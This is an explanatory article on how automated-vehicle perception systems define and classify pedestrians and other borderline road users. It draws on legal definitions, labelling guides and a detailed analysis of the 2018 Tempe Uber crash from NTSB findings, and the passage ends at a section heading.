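# Borderline road users and the definition of a pedestrian in automated driving

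## Why a machine needs a definition of "pedestrian"

An automated vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver for at least part of a journey. It tracks its surroundings with a perception system, which is software that turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a class. A class is one of a fixed set of categories, such as vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian. Engineers choose these categories before the car goes on the road, and the system has to put every object it then detects into one of them.

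Most of the protection an automated car gives people outside it depends on the class "pedestrian". An adult walking along a pavement clearly belongs in that class, but streets also hold people pushing bicycles, wheelchair users, e-scooter riders, police officers directing traffic, people in animal costumes, mannequins, and life-size photographs of people on the sides of buses. Some of these are borderline cases, because competent people disagree about how to classify them and official definitions differ. A human driver can slow down for a strange figure without classifying it, but the developers of a perception system have to decide beforehand how to classify such figures or leave the decision to whoever labels their training images.

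### From sensor to brake

If a man steps off the kerb onto a marked crossing 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car will reach the crossing in just under three seconds.

The sensors deliver pixels, laser returns and radar echoes, none of which belongs to any object yet. Detection picks out the part of the data that some object occupies and puts a box round it. Classification then gives the object one label from the fixed set. Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025), in *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes*, a survey of driving datasets, describe the usual method: a neural network computes a score $z_k$ for each class $k$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities,

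$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

after which the object gets a single class, normally the most probable one. The probabilities always add up to one over the classes on the list. So an object of a kind that nobody thought to list still receives a listed label, unless the designers included "unknown" among them. And if the man is carrying a large parcel and the network gives 0.48 for pedestrian and 0.41 for cyclist, the later steps may see only the word "pedestrian" and nothing of the near-tie. (Many systems detect and classify in a single network, but they still produce two separate answers, a place and a label.)

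The tracker then gives each object an identity and keeps it from one moment to the next, which produces a trajectory, as Sun (2025) explains in *Building Towards End-to-End Machine Learning Autonomy*, written for the driverless-car company Motional. The object's past positions, called its tracking history, are used to calculate its speed and direction. At this stage the object's class begins to affect the car's behaviour. In the Autoware Foundation's *multi_object_tracker*, part of an open-source driving system, the limits on size and distance for matching a new box to an old object depend on the class label. The tracker also has separate motion models for pedestrians, bicycles, cars and unknown objects, and it runs the pedestrian and bicycle models side by side so that an object can pass from one to the other. By default, TIER IV's *autoware multi object tracker* likewise uses one combined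 tracker for pedestrians, bicycles and motorcycles, and another for cars, trucks and buses. An object whose label switches between "pedestrian" and "bicycle" can therefore stay in the same tracker, but a switch between "pedestrian" and "car" is harder to handle. Loss of tracking history after changes of class contributed to the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona.

Path prediction estimates where the man will go next. Autoware's module for this needs his label as an input, according to *map_based_prediction*. Another prediction package, listed in the robot software catalogue ROS Index, assumes that pedestrians keep a constant velocity with some variation for changes of intent, that vehicles follow their lanes, and that cyclists do a mixture of both. The label can also determine whether an object gets a prediction at all. If an engineer sets the module in the Autoware Foundation's *autoware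 simpl prediction* to vehicles and pedestrians, it publishes predictions for only cars and pedestrians, so a cyclist gets none. Researchers are still studying how much prediction should differ by class. *Road User Specific Trajectory Prediction in Mixed Traffic Using Map Data* (Boekema, Moustafa and colleagues, 2025) examines this question component by component.

The label matters most for a stationary object, because its tracking history gives no speed to extrapolate. In the three seconds available, a post will not move, a person waiting at the kerb could walk about 4 metres, and a cyclist who sets off and averages 5 metres a second could cover 15.

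Last, the car plans and brakes. When pedestrians or cyclists are on a crossing, the software in Autoware's *category crosswalk* stops the car before the stop line until they have cleared the crossing. A car should brake for any solid object directly in its path, whatever the label. The class matters earlier, while the man is still beside the path and the software has to determine whether to slow down for him. Commercial systems may divide the work differently, and their makers publish less about it, but some version of this decision is hard to avoid.

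### How a definition reaches the machine

A neural network learns what counts as a pedestrian from labelled examples and never receives a written definition. Developers start with a perception requirement, which states what the system must detect, under which conditions and how reliably. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) gives the example "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters". Someone then writes a labelling guide that tells human annotators which class to give each object. The annotators label a large collection of images or lidar scans, and a training procedure adjusts the network until its answers match theirs as closely as possible. If the guide leaves out skateboarders, each annotator decides alone how to label them, and the network learns a mix of their choices.

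The labels also involve compromises. For the KITTI benchmark, a widely used test of driving perception, cvlibs' *Object Tracking Evaluation (2D bounding-boxes)* records that the team hired annotators to draw three-dimensional boxes in lidar data. A single box of fixed size often fitted a walking person badly, so the team also had workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, mark the left and right edges. The team labelled eight classes but scores only "Car" and "Pedestrian", the only two with enough examples, so road users in the other six classes do not count towards the results.

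A system can go wrong about people in two ways. A missed detection is a real person whom the system does not report as a person; it can kill someone. A false detection is a report of a person where there is none, and it makes the car brake for nothing, with some risk of a collision from behind. Testers usually express the two error rates through recall and precision, which Huang and colleagues define in the standard way:

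$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{people correctly reported}}{\text{all people present}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{people correctly reported}}{\text{all reports of people}}$$

Precision and recall both depend on who counts as a pedestrian. A test set might contain 1,000 people on foot and 20 in wheelchairs. System A detects everyone on foot but no wheelchair users, while system B detects all 1,020 people. If the labelling guide restricts the class to people on foot, A scores 100% on both measures, and B's precision is 98% because the 20 wheelchair users it detects count as false detections. Under this guide, A ranks above B, although A is more dangerous because it misses wheelchair users. If the guide includes wheelchair users, B scores 100% on both measures and A's recall falls to 98%.

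### Dictionaries and body parts

Looking up "pedestrian" in a dictionary does not settle its meaning, because each definition relies on a supposedly simpler term that also needs defining. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers mostly from French aerospace, rail and car companies, gives an example. It starts with Merriam-Webster's definition, "a person going on foot", which excludes wheelchair users, so it replaces "pedestrian" with "person". That is closer to the intended meaning, but "person" is very ambiguous, and its dictionary entry leads to "human", which does not help much.

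The definition "a person going on foot" is fairly clear but gives the wrong answer. In a footnote to the white paper, Delseny and colleagues allow that a specification built on it might be invalid rather than ambiguous. "Person" tends to be vague and is also too broad, since it includes bus passengers. Delseny and colleagues concede that every definition outside mathematics has this problem, but they think it is worse in machine learning because the concept in the specification, a human, is so far from the data the system has, an array of pixels.

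Perhaps the answer is to describe the body instead. Salay and Czarnecki, who were examining how far ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, can apply to learned software, work through this option formally. Let $F(I)$ be the right answer, yes or no, to whether image $I$ shows a pedestrian, and read $\models$ as "satisfies". A sufficient condition picks out images that are certainly in the class, and a necessary condition rules out images that certainly are not:

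$$I \models C_{suf} \Rightarrow F(I) = \text{yes}, \qquad F(I) = \text{yes} \Rightarrow I \models C_{nec}$$

Their sufficient condition for a pedestrian is an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, appropriately connected and standing. Their necessary condition is a height under 8 feet (2.4 metres). Both hold only "with high likelihood", since a realistic mannequin, for example, meets the first condition but is not a pedestrian. Someone sitting in a wheelchair fails the first condition, as does someone with one arm or with their head hidden behind a parked van. All of them meet the height condition, but so does a dustbin, so the two conditions can't settle whether the wheelchair user or the dustbin is a pedestrian.

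The anatomical rule has a deeper problem, which they call the grounding problem. To check an image against the rule, software needs definitions of a leg, a torso, an arm and a head. None of these has a complete definition in terms of pixels either, so the rule replaces one concept that nobody can fully specify with four more. A long coat hides the legs, for example, and an artificial leg may look nothing like a natural one. A jointed wire-frame model of the body partly solves the problem because software can match it against pixels directly, but developers still have to train part of such a model on examples.

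Salay and Czarnecki want developers to write the strongest partial specification they can, along with separate requirements for the training and test data. They consider a training set insufficient on its own because it is finite and may not represent what the car will meet, whereas a rule covers an unlimited number of cases. Delseny and colleagues rely more on the data. They argue that examples may sometimes be the only way to specify the function, so the dataset should count as part of the specification and meet the same standards of correctness and completeness. Both positions still call for words as well as examples. For borderline road users, the warning about finite data seems more pressing, because these people are rare in most street scenes and a dataset can easily contain too few of them to specify anything.

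A car needs to distinguish pedestrians from other obstacles to predict paths and to give way at a crossing, and an obstacle detector does not distinguish a person waiting at the kerb from a post. Salay and Czarnecki understate this need. They point out that engineers can specify "detect obstacles within 10 meters" precisely and program it by conventional means, and that a car that detects every obstacle has detected every pedestrian. They consider this enough for plain avoidance, but see a need for the pedestrian class when a collision is unavoidable and the car must choose what to hit.

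### What traffic law means by the word

Legislators faced the same problem long before software developers did. The main international text is the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), usually called the Vienna Convention. Article 1 defines "cycle", "moped", "driver" and two dozen other terms, but not "pedestrian", although Article 20 sets out how pedestrians must behave and Article 21 how drivers must behave towards them. A "driver" includes anyone who guides cattle or saddle animals on a road, so a woman leading a horse on foot is a driver. The rules for pedestrians cover people pushing a bicycle, but recommend that they keep to the opposite side of the road from other walkers.

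For states that joined it, the United Nations' *European Agreement Supplementing the Convention on Road Traffic* (1971) fills part of the gap. Its annex lists people who "shall be treated as pedestrians":

- people pushing or pulling a pram, a wheelchair or any other small vehicle without an engine;
- people pushing a cycle or moped;
- disabled people in wheelchairs that they propel themselves or that move at walking pace.

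A later consolidated text of the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* still does not define "pedestrian" and refers readers to this annex for additional definitions. The annex does not define the word either. Its drafters took the basic meaning for granted and listed further groups that count as pedestrians.

American state codes define a pedestrian as a person on foot, then add other road users. The Arizona Legislature's *28-101. Definitions*, which applies in the state where the Tempe crash happened, covers "any person afoot" and users of wheelchairs and electric personal assistive mobility devices, which are self-balancing machines of the Segway type. It excludes users of manual wheelchairs that qualify as bicycles, such as a racing wheelchair with three wheels on the ground, any of them more than sixteen inches across. The Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Vehicle Code* (1949)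 also covers "any person afoot", and a 2018 act added people with a mobility disability who use a powered device. California's definition, in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, includes anyone using a human-powered conveyance other than a bicycle.

The white paper tried to fix the definition by finding a better word, while legislatures kept the old word and lengthened the list of what it covers. These lists differ from place to place and always lag behind the devices people ride. Courts can work with them because a judge has months to decide whether a new device belongs, whereas the car at the crossing had three seconds.

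### Four questions under one label

Much of the disagreement about borderline cases comes from using one label to settle four different matters:

- Is this a human body that can be hurt?
- How can it move?
- What does traffic law owe it?
- Can it give orders to traffic?

This reference introduces the division to compare the cases, and none of the laws and papers above uses it. For an adult walking across a crossing, the first three answers agree, so the word "pedestrian" conveys them all, and the answer to the fourth question is no.

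How much harm a collision would do depends on whether it could injure someone. The walker, the cyclist and the woman with the horse could all be injured, however they are travelling. The term "vulnerable road user" comes close to this idea, though its scope varies between documents. Under the consolidated Convention, drivers are to take extra care with "the most vulnerable road-users", such as pedestrians and cyclists, and particularly children, elderly people and disabled people.

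Tracking and path prediction depend on how a road user moves, and the legal class can mislead about that. Arizona law treats riders of self-balancing devices as pedestrians, but the devices may go up to 15 miles an hour, or nearly 7 metres a second. In three seconds a rider can travel 20 metres, about five times as far as a walker. A prediction module that used the statute's classes would predict the wrong position for such a rider.

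A person's legal protection can depend entirely on whether they count as a "pedestrian", even though the classification doesn't change how easily they can be injured. In the California Court of Appeal case *Jermane v. Forfar*, the injured party had been riding a human-powered scooter, which was not a vehicle under the code at the time. The court observed that unless he was a "pedestrian", he had none of the rights or duties that the traffic rules gave to road users.

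Under Article 6 of the United Nations Convention, road users must promptly obey an authorised official who is directing traffic, and the official's instructions take precedence over signs, signals and the ordinary rules. The official is usually on foot, often in the middle of a junction. A car that classes her only as a pedestrian may wait for her to move out of the way when she is signalling it to proceed.

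## The 2018 Tempe crash: a woman walking a bicycle

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, pushing a bicycle. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. The car was a Volvo XC90 sport utility vehicle that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. The software had been in control for about 19 minutes, and an Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over if it failed. Arizona law counted Herzberg as a pedestrian. In the last six seconds before the crash, the software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicyclist and "other", but never as a pedestrian, although it had that label available.

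The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months on the crash. Its *Vehicle Automation Report* covers the software. The final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the agency's findings and its view of the cause. To describe the software's behaviour, both documents rely on data that Uber supplied, including a playback of the sensor output, which investigators used to build their timeline.

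### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane, and Herzberg was crossing from its left. When the radar first detected her, she was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead and 10 feet (3 metres) out from the kerb of the central median. She still had to cross the left-hand through lane before she reached the car's lane.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | In the car's path? |
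|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | No |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | No |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Stationary | No |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane | No |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | No |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | No |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane | No |
| 1.5 | Other ("unknown" in the automation report) | Stationary | Partly |
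| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Fully |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Fully |

Each entry applies until the next one. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer right around Herzberg, whom it treated as a stationary object. By 1.2 seconds, she was further into the lane and the car no longer had room to steer past her. The software then registered an emergency for the first time. It held back braking for one second, and with 0.2 seconds left it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

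The car slowed from 44 to 39 mph for a planned right turn at the next junction. Herzberg's presence had almost no effect on this drop in speed.

### Why the predicted path kept coming out wrong

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its tracking history and from a "goal" that depended on its class. The software normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. It gave no goal to an object classed as "other", treated it as stationary, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk also got no goal, but the software might still predict from their observed speed that they would cross, if it kept detecting them as pedestrians.

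Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. At 4.2 seconds before impact, it classified Herzberg as a vehicle and, with no earlier positions to use, predicted that she would stay where she was. By 3.9 seconds, it had a few new positions, combined them with the goal it assumed for a vehicle, and predicted that she would travel straight up the left lane. Over the next second or so, her class switched back and forth several times, and each time the software stopped using the positions it had gathered.

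The road's dimensions allow a rough calculation of what could have been predicted from those lost positions (the arithmetic here is not the NTSB's). Herzberg was 3 metres from the median kerb 5.6 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds, when the NTSB places her just inside the left through lane, she was about 6 metres from it, so she had covered 3 metres in 1.7 seconds, or nearly 1.8 metres a second. At that pace she would be about 13 metres from the kerb when the car arrived, which was inside the car's lane, about 10 to 14 metres from the kerb. Sensor noise would have made a real estimate less exact, but the two positions were enough to predict the collision almost four seconds ahead without using her classification.

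Some safety engineers drew the same lesson when the first documents came out. On a mailing list for system safety, Peter Bernard Ladkin of Bielefeld University pointed out that software built this way could not apply a rule such as "whatever this is, it is moving so that we are going to hit it". He thought any decent process for identifying hazards would have caught the reset. Replying from Honeywell in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, Driscoll (2019) went further and asked why developers classify obstacles at all, when a car only needs to separate things it must not hit from things it can, such as blown snow and plastic bags. Herzberg was already walking, so those two classes and a record of her movement would probably have been enough. They would help less with someone standing still at the kerb, where the label matters most.

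The lost history can't be the whole explanation. Between 2.6 and 1.5 seconds the label stayed at "bicycle", so the software had about a second of unbroken history. Herzberg walked close to 2 metres sideways in that time, yet the software still predicted a bicycle riding up the left lane. It looks as if the goal of following the lane outweighed the sideways movement, or the software needed more than a second to register it. An engineer who sees only a wrong predicted path cannot tell whether the prediction software or the label it received is at fault. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) uses the Tempe crash to illustrate this difficulty and proposes rerunning such events with one component corrected at a time. Nobody has published a test of that kind for Tempe, but the second of steady "bicycle" suggests that both components were at fault.

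Unstable labels are common in tracking software. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) describes a roadside system that classified 47 of 48 road users correctly for most of the time it tracked them. It misclassified a cyclist riding straight towards the sensor, whose narrow outline resembled a pedestrian's. An object's label could still change several times while the system's estimate of its size was growing, and the paper suggests adding a memory that favours the most probable class over the whole track. Uber's software did roughly the opposite, discarding an object's earlier record when it assigned a new label.

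An automated vehicle can also lose track of a person for reasons that have little to do with its list of classes. In 2023 a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors company, ran over a woman in San Francisco moments after a human-driven Nissan had hit her. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the robotaxi had tracked her for about 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her. It stopped tracking her 0.9 seconds after that impact, and from then on detected and classified her only intermittently.

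### What later accounts got wrong

Meyer (2018), in *Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn’t Prevent the Deadly Arizona*, relayed an early report by the news site The Information that the software had detected Herzberg and her bicycle but "didn't need to react right away", apparently because of how Uber had tuned it. According to the timeline, which is more specific, the software had nothing to react to until 1.5 seconds before impact because its predictions had put nothing in the car's path before then.

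The software never recognised a pedestrian, though other accounts give the impression that it did at least some of the time. Ryan et al. (2024), in *What's my role?*, write that the classifier failed to "consistently" categorise her as a pedestrian with a bicycle, but the software had no such class. According to *Fast or Accurate?* (2022), different sensors gave conflicting information about whether there was a pedestrian in front of the car, and the car "wrestled with" the question. No sensor reported a pedestrian, and after the first radar detection the classification switched only between labels from the lidar.

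The most common error concerns jaywalking, the American term for crossing a road where the rules do not allow it. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* said that the software could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. Beene and Levin's *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* (Bloomberg, 2019) said that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers. The error persists in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), which reprints a version in which the software misclassified Herzberg because nobody had programmed it "to classify a jaywalker".

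The journalists' mistake is partly understandable, because the NTSB itself wrote in the automation report that the system never classified her as a pedestrian "because" she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and the final report repeats the sentence. The analysis later in the final report separates the failure to identify her from the way the software predicted pedestrians' movements. Uber's software could in principle detect and identify pedestrians anywhere, but it would not assign them the goal of crossing between junctions. It also failed to identify Herzberg as a pedestrian, and the NTSB offers no specific reason for that beyond the general difficulty of the task.

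The software did not account for people crossing where they aren't permitted to, so a perception requirement that only added a class for jaywalkers would not have fixed the problem. Its designers had treated the rule about where people may cross as a prediction of where they would. Uber had good reason to expect jaywalkers. Its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and the company trained them for such encounters on a closed course with motorised dummies.

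### When braking had to start

A car cannot brake at full force instantly, and Uber's software had two limits of its own. It could decelerate at no more than 7 metres per second squared, and the deceleration could change by no more than 5 metres per second cubed, a quantity that engineers call jerk. The following calculation is arithmetic from those limits and appears in neither NTSB document. At 45 mph, or 20.1 metres a second, the braking takes $7/5 = 1.4$ seconds to build up to its maximum. In that time the car travels

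$$d_1 = 20.1 \times 1.4 - \frac{5 \times 1.4^3}{6} \approx 25.9 \text{ m}$$

and slows to

$$v_1 = 20.1 - \frac{5 \times 1.4^2}{2} = 15.2 \text{ m/s}$$

From there it brakes at the maximum until it stops:

$$d_2 = \frac{15.2^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 16.5 \text{ m}$$

The car needed about 42 metres in total to stop. At 20.1 metres a second it covers that distance in 2.1 seconds, so the software had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact to stop short of Herzberg. The real car was already slowing for its turn, so at each moment it was slightly closer to her than a constant speed implies, and this moves the deadline to 2.2 or 2.3 seconds before impact.

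From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the software classified the woman as a bicycle and predicted that she would stay in the next lane. Braking was not needed under that prediction, and the last chance to stop the car fully within the software's own braking limits passed during that second.

The car did not need to stop completely to avoid Herzberg, though. She had nearly crossed its lane when it reached her, so it would have missed her if it had slowed enough to arrive somewhat later.

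### A second without braking

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and, by design, delayed its response for one second, which Uber called action suppression. The delay applied whenever avoiding a collision would take more braking or jerk than the system's limits allowed. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision after the delay, the software braked as hard as they allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, because it was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

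Uber told investigators that it had introduced action suppression because false alarms could trigger extreme and needless manoeuvres. Ladkin considered the comfort of company executives on test rides a poor reason for such a feature, but the danger from following traffic a good one. Uber's cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle had rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of them, if any, followed needless braking.

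Suppressing false alarms in this way makes sense only if somebody else is ready to respond to real ones. Uber gave that job to the operator, but the software did not tell her when a suppression period began. The car alerted her at the end of the one-second suppression period, 0.2 seconds before impact, not at the start as IEEE Spectrum reported.

Whether Herzberg would have lived if the software had braked at once seems to depend on the limits on its braking. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was doing 43 mph with a little over 20 metres to go. With the jerk limit in force, braking force would still have been building when the car reached her, and it would have hit her at roughly 35 mph instead of 39. Police measurements on that stretch of road showed that the car could decelerate at 0.92 g (9 metres per second squared), enough to stop from 43 mph in about 21 metres, almost exactly the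 distance it had left. Real brakes take a moment to reach full force, so some contact was still likely, but at a far lower speed. On these figures, the jerk limit did more harm in the final second than the suppression of braking.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed most of the features described above. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing between junctions. Uber had removed action suppression, and the car now braked in an emergency even if braking could only lessen the impact. The jerk limit had risen from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. If the braking limit stayed at 7 metres per second squared, the higher jerk limit alone cuts the stopping distance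 from 45 mph to about 32 metres, and the deadline for braking from 2.1 seconds before impact to 1.6.

The company also turned Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking (AEB) back on. Uber had switched these off during automated driving because Volvo's radars used the same frequencies as Uber's, and because the brakes could not prioritize commands from two systems. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system would take priority. It also put a second employee in each car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the employee in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

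According to Uber, false alarms did not increase after it removed action suppression. That is reassuring for a car limited to 25 mph, but it is weak evidence of how often the same software would brake needlessly at 45 mph.

At the NTSB's request, Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software to estimate what the changes would have meant for Herzberg. Uber reported that this version correctly classified her as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It also reported that the software predicted she would cross in front of the car and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact. By the figures above, that left nearly twice the distance needed to stop.

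Uber ran this simulation itself, and neither NTSB document mentions an independent check. The September version also included changes that weren't made in response to the crash, so we can't tell from the result which changes made the difference. Uber's engineers had also had six months to study the crash by then. The simulation is decent evidence that the new software could handle Herzberg on Mill Avenue, but much weaker evidence that it could handle other people with unusual outlines.

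### Did the wrong label kill her?

The NTSB gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It lists as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people who supervise a reliable machine to stop watching it. The agency blames all three on a poor safety culture. It also lists Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The agency mentions classification only in its detailed findings, where it concludes that Uber "did not adequately manage the anticipated safety risk" of software that could fail to classify a pedestrian and predict her path.

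*The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) misstates the NTSB's conclusion. Abhishek Gupta, summarising an article in *Wired*, writes there that the "major culprit" in the NTSB's analysis was software that made no allowance for people outside crosswalks and misclassified the woman. His broader point, that it would be wrong to put all the blame on the operator, is closer to what the agency found.

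The NTSB's reasoning starts with the fact that the car was running test software. Developers expect such software to make errors, so public safety depends on other safeguards to prevent those errors from causing collisions, and there were very few in Tempe.

The operator was the main safeguard. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. Four nights later, in the same lighting, a police officer driving the car slowly towards the scene could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres). The NTSB calculates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and respond, and would likely have avoided her or at least reduced the impact. That estimate seems cautious,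 because it allows 2.1 seconds for the car to stop (a different figure from the braking deadline above), but a car braking that hard from 44 mph travels only about 21 metres, which it would otherwise cover in 1.1 seconds.

Volvo's braking system was another safeguard, but Uber had switched it off. Volvo simulated the crash with its standard system active and no response from the driver, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 runs and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The system would have begun to brake 1.4 seconds before impact, which in the 17 runs slowed the car enough for her to walk clear. Volvo had an interest in the result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, gives it some independent support. In that test, a standard XC90 travelling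 at the same speed either avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two employees in each test car. It then cut this to one, partly to run more cars. Every car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan. The NTSB cites decades of research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and it regards the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of complacency. This is a little hard to reconcile with its decision to name her lapse as the probable cause. Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable", and noted that the operator had completed the same route 73 times.

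The NTSB does not assign legal blame. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled out of court with Herzberg's family, as Ryan et al. recount. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

The misclassification was part of the chain of events, but it is hard to call it the cause. Either an attentive operator or Volvo's braking system would probably have saved Herzberg. So would a path prediction that gave proper weight to her sideways movement, even if the software had still labeled her a bicycle. The correct label alone would have been less certain to save her, because Uber's software assigned no goal to a pedestrian in the middle of that road, and the NTSB says only that it "might" have predicted her crossing from her speed. The software would also have had to keep the label steady for long enough to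 measure that speed before it was too late to brake.

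## People with bicycles, strollers and loads

Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue, and Uber's software had no class for a person doing that. Anyone who writes a labelling guide has to decide whether to label such a combination of person and object as a pedestrian, a cyclist or a separate class, and whether the bounding box should enclose the person, the object or both. The box matters because a car plans its clearance from the box's edge.

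### Where the box ends

Scale AI labels training data for other companies, and its *Private Docs Introduction*, whose change log ends in June 2021, lists standard classes for this work. The class "Pedestrian with Object" covers people pushing a bicycle, motorcycle, cart or stroller, and people holding something large, such as a sign or a baby. A single box encloses the person and the object. Everyday bags do not count as objects, and two adults holding hands get separate boxes.

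The company also offers a "Stroller" class for lidar. Its box includes the child, and the person pushing the stroller gets a separate box. A customer who orders both classes therefore has two incompatible rules for the same person and stroller. The child doesn't get a separate box under either rule.

*CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017) labels about 35,000 people in European street images. For each pedestrian or rider, an annotator drew a line from the top of the head to the midpoint between the feet, and software turned it into a box 0.41 times as wide as it was tall. Because the ratio is fixed, anything the person pushes or carries doesn't widen the box. The dataset defines anyone walking, running or standing as a pedestrian, and anyone riding a bicycle or motorbike as a rider.

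| Person | Scale AI | CityPersons |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a bicycle | Pedestrian with Object, one box round both | Pedestrian, box fitted to the body |
| Pushing a stroller | One box round both, or two separate boxes | Pedestrian, box fitted to the body |
| Wearing a backpack | Pedestrian, box fitted to the body | Pedestrian, box fitted to the body |
| Riding a bicycle | Cyclist, one box round both | Rider, box fitted to the body |

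Benchmarks usually accept a detection only if its overlap with the labelled box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover, is at least 0.5. Under the CityPersons rule, a woman 1.75 metres tall gets a box 0.72 metres wide. Seen from the side, a box that also includes her 1.8-metre bicycle is two and a half times as wide, so the ratio is about 0.4. If a detector is trained on one convention and tested on the other, the benchmark will count a missed detection and a false detection even though the detector found her.

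On the road, a system that fits a box only to the person pushing a pram can also misjudge when the pram will enter the car's lane. The front of the pram is nearly a metre ahead of the box, so at walking pace it enters the lane about 0.6 seconds earlier. In that time, a car at 50 km/h travels 9 metres. A separate box for the pram solves this if the system detects prams reliably. The nuScenes benchmark doesn't score stroller detection, so a good result there doesn't show whether a system can do this.

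A joint box covers the whole outline, but it doesn't show where the body is, and it has to split if the man lets go of the pram. Under Scale AI's rule for changes of class, when a cyclist gets off and starts to push, annotators end the old track and start a new one with a new label. Data labelled this way contain no example of one person continuing through the change, so they don't train a tracker to keep a person's history when the class changes, which is when Uber's software discarded Herzberg's.

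### One foot on the ground

Many guides count people who walk or stand as pedestrians and people who ride as riders, so a cyclist sitting on the saddle at a red light fits neither category. *Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual solution, which is to count anyone with at least one foot on the ground as a pedestrian. An annotator can apply this rule quickly to a single photograph, and it sensibly classes anyone pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian.

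The rule works less well for a cyclist waiting at a traffic light. It classes her as a pedestrian while she has one foot on the ground and as a rider once she lifts it. Path prediction needs the right class just before she sets off, because she will soon be much further along than a walker would be, but the rule labels her a pedestrian until she is already moving.

Someone who stands on one pedal and pushes along the ground with the other foot is a pedestrian during each push and a rider in between. At one push a second, the correct label changes twice a second while the person's speed hardly changes. An annotator who follows the rule will produce the kind of flickering label that caused problems in Tempe.

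Feet are also among the first things that a parked car hides. Schwirten and colleagues show street photographs in which nobody can tell whether a foot touches the ground, and others in which it is unclear whether the person is on a vehicle. A guide could set a default for these cases, such as always labelling a person as a rider when at least one leg is hidden. Schwirten and colleagues accept that such defaults settle more cases, but argue that no finite list will settle all of them and that annotators forget rules when a guide gets long. Vague guides cause problems too. A practitioner quoted in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) says that annotators decide "depending on distance or shape", so a second person has to correct them.

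The one-foot rule classifies people by their posture at one instant, but automated driving depends on what the person can do next. A rule based on whether someone is on the bicycle or beside it would probably work better, because cyclists who are waiting or scooting would count as riders throughout. In some photographs, hidden legs would still make it impossible to tell.

### Measuring disagreement

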